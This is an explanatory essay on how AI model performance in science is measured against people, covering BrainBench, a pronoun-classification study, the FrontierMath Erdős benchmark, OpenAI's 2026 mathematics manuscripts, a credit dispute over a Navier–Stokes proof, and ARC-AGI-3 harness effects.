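Predicting how an experiment will turn out is more useful. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on abstracts (the summaries at the start of scientific papers) from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. As *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains, each question gives a study's background and method with two versions of the findings, only one of which is real. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence and expertise.

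The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, so the models did not have to answer in words. A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. In one illustration, the two versions have perplexities of 1.46 and 2.17, so the first counts as the model's choice. The size of the difference measures the model's confidence.

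The models beat the experts, and BrainGPT, which had extra training on neuroscience papers, did better still. Like the experts, the models were more likely to be right when they were confident. The models probably outperformed the experts because the literature contains the results of far more similar experiments than one person can read and remember. A model can interpolate among those results even if no paper in its training data reports the new one.

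*Beyond Human-Like Processing* also tested models trained on scientific text in reverse order, which did about as well as models trained on ordinary text. This result bears on Christiano's question of whether a model's skill comes from copying human reasoning. A model trained on reversed text is unlikely to be imitating a neuroscientist who reasons from a method to a result, and has more probably learned which findings tend to go with which methods.

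There are three reasons not to treat this as a full test of scientific foresight. Findings often appear in preprints or conference talks before journal publication, which could make the real abstract more familiar to a model. The altered abstract may also contain slightly odd wording, which a method based on perplexity would detect very well. Finally, someone had already chosen the question, designed the study and reduced the possible outcomes to two, which is help that a researcher deciding what to try next doesn't have.

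### Which people the model has to beat

A study of pronouns shows how much the choice of people can change the result. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, gave 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt the same job, which was to classify uses of "they" in Reddit comments. The word can refer to a group (plural), to anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt" (generic), or to one particular person (singular). The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5 per cent of the time. The human results varied widely:

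| Human comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Online workers who said they had skills in English language | 68.5% |
| Online workers without that background | 69.0% |
| Average of the better half of the experts, after screening | 78.5% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Best individual | 95.7% |

The model beats the online workers by 26 percentage points and the local students by 14, although both groups were supposed to be experts. Testing it only against the online workers would greatly overstate its lead over a good research assistant. It is also uncertain which group is better, since there were only seven local students and their advantage over the online workers was not statistically significant.

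The model falls just short of superhuman if the standard is the best individual expert. But each person labelled only 48 comments, while the models labelled all of them. On the comments that the best expert labelled, the best model scored 89.9 per cent, so the expert's lead was about three comments. The expert's score was also the highest of 73 on a short test, so luck probably contributed to it.

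The vote scored lower than the best individual, probably because many voters shared some mistakes. For example, the instructions told annotators to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people called them generic, a label that also fits the general definition. The models tended to follow the instruction. Hartmann has since revised the categories, though accepting "generic" as correct would have raised the 78.5 per cent figure by only about one point.

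Hartmann assigned the correct labels, and a linguist colleague agreed with most of them, so accuracy here means agreement with one careful expert. The models' training data may well have included some of these comments, which date from 2013 to 2022, but probably not with these labels. Applying a definition from the prompt to a new comment is a fairly ordinary kind of recombination. The models' consistency may explain much of the rest of their advantage, because an hour of labelling makes people tired and some of the online workers seem to have paid little attention.

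### Problems that nobody had solved

In mathematics, researchers can test a model on problems that people have tried and failed to solve, provided the problems are still unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, did not know about.

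*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is designed to test models on open mathematical conjectures under controlled conditions. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

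Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could run programs, use algebra software and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Including the first run, it solved five problems at least once:

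| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts mattered for two of these problems, as in studies that measure pass@k, but Astra solved two others every time. All 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems failed. Successful and failed attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon".

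Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open question that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. For a set of n numbers, the powers of two give a largest number of 2ⁿ/2, and mathematicians had brought this down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ for large sets. Erdős believed that the largest number could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction, however small.

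This is superhuman in the sense that nobody had managed it in more than 90 years, but it doesn't show that Astra is a better mathematician than the best people. Bloom chose only problems that no one had solved, so people would score zero however good they were. A model whose strengths differ from people's could solve a few of these problems and still fail on many that mathematicians have solved. A fairer comparison would count how many of the 68 problems people and models each solve from now on, given similar effort.

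The test could also underestimate a model, because a proof counts only if the model can write it in Lean. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

### Known methods or new ideas

That 18-page proof concerned the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to optimal. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics.

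Much of this proof's power came from an existing theorem, so it fits the description of recombination, but that does not make it minor. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Models are trained on text about every branch of mathematics, while most mathematicians know only a few well, so models have an advantage in finding such connections.

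Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure, and that their solutions only slightly modified well-known techniques. He considers the unit distance problem and two others different because many mathematicians had worked on them. He expected that solutions to most of his 68 problems would contain important new ideas, though he allowed that some might be surprisingly simple.

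The first solutions are mixed evidence for that expectation. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra's disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra to construct a series of matrices, then builds the sets of numbers from them. Its disproof of problem 74, about how many colours a certain kind of infinite network needs, is elementary. Both disproofs use familiar tools, but nobody had combined them in this way. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that mathematicians have not yet fully understood these proofs, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

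Repeated attempts give some evidence against simple recall. After a quick examination, the researchers judged that Astra used three different arguments across its six disproofs of problem 74, and three across its four proofs of problem 126. If the model had memorised an unpublished proof, we would expect it to give much the same argument each time. Its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which is consistent with the model either recalling a proof or finding one itself.

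Adamczewski and Bloom report that the mathematician Terence Tao describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Further along, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. For proofs of that kind, it is useful to ask how hard the combination was to find.

One way to judge that difficulty is to see whether other models can find the same combination. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would cost about 2,000 dollars at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who noted that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of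 the ten results in ordinary chats.

So at least some of this ability existed before anyone asked the right question. But someone who asks about a result after its announcement already knows a proof exists, and the wording of the question may reveal whether to prove or disprove the statement, which can save much of the search. The 2,000 dollars also exclude the cost of failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted failing on other major problems without disclosing how many it had tried.

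### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

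The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. If most of the manuscripts are correct, their breadth will be as remarkable as any single proof, because no mathematician works at research level in so many fields. A large group of specialists could cover the same range, but perhaps not as quickly.

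The checking is far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or repairable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

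Mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out. A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement captures the original problem. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal Lean check.

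Some of the papers are hard to follow, which makes it difficult for experts to tell whether the proofs contain new ideas. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

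The release did raise the score on Bloom's 68 problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the test, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them through the October manuscripts. This is a large increase in two months, but the new total is not comparable with Astra's first score, because a different model produced the manuscripts without the test's limits on cost, time and number of attempts.

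It is not known whether the model itself posed any of the problems in the manuscripts. This question matters more for the limits of recombination, because in the experiments on combining facts, researchers always chose what to combine and wrote the question. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model may have posed some of the 4,000 problems, which were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

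If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do a part of research that may be harder than proving theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to come up with the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) than to prove them. A list of all the problems the model proposed, including dull and false ones, would show how good it is at this. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would be a useful start.

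### Whose idea was it?

Even a correct proof may not show what a model contributed when people are working on the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the claimed proof is that the equations for three-dimensional fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI said that the model developed the proof in 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

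Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. According to Information Age, they also alleged that the company then spent about $15 million worth of computing power to find the solution. OpenAI has denied the allegations.

The published proof would look the same whoever is right. If the model had the mathematicians' notes, it may have completed an argument whose hardest idea came from people. Otherwise, it found a route that leading specialists were still looking for. There are also intermediate possibilities. For example, knowing only that experts thought a certain approach was promising could rule out most of the alternatives. Similarly, someone who chooses the decisive evidence for a historical model has already done part of what Einstein had to do.

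To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could take a copy of the model from before any possible contact with the mathematicians' work, give it only the published literature and run it several times with the same budget. Success would show that the model did not need their ideas, but failure would be harder to interpret because the first run might have been lucky. Only OpenAI could do this, and outsiders would also need to see the training records and the prompts.

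Such disputes will probably become more common as scientists use these models for unpublished work. Their drafts, failed attempts and conjectures pass through the developers' systems, where a search of the public literature would not find them. Tests like FrontierMath Erdős reduce the problem by isolating the model from the internet and recording what it does, but they cannot reveal everything in its training data.

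### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, uses unfamiliar tasks to try to avoid the problem of training data. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge, such as people might get from everyday experience of objects, and people can solve all of them.

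ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different sets of scores for the same model. They come from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories:

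| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons with the Standard harness, but not with the other harness. This may be because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

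Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The headline overstates the harness's role, because remembering earlier reasoning helps only a model that reasons well. People playing these games also remember their recent thoughts, so the higher score is arguably better for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

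In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer version of Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although users complained of faults. The score would be an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point if the model used the Provider Adapter harness, but a very large improvement if it used the Standard harness.

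A perfect score would only match what people can do, but Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, which is stronger evidence that it outperforms people. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Both techniques are common in human text, so Astra seems to have applied familiar methods to unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning on other games may also have taught it to explore efficiently, but outsiders cannot check what it was trained on.

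Outperforming the median person is a low standard for calling a system superhuman. ARC Prize has tested many people on these games, so it could compare Astra with the person who needed the fewest actions on each level. That standard would be harder to beat than any single player, because different people would set the record on different levels.
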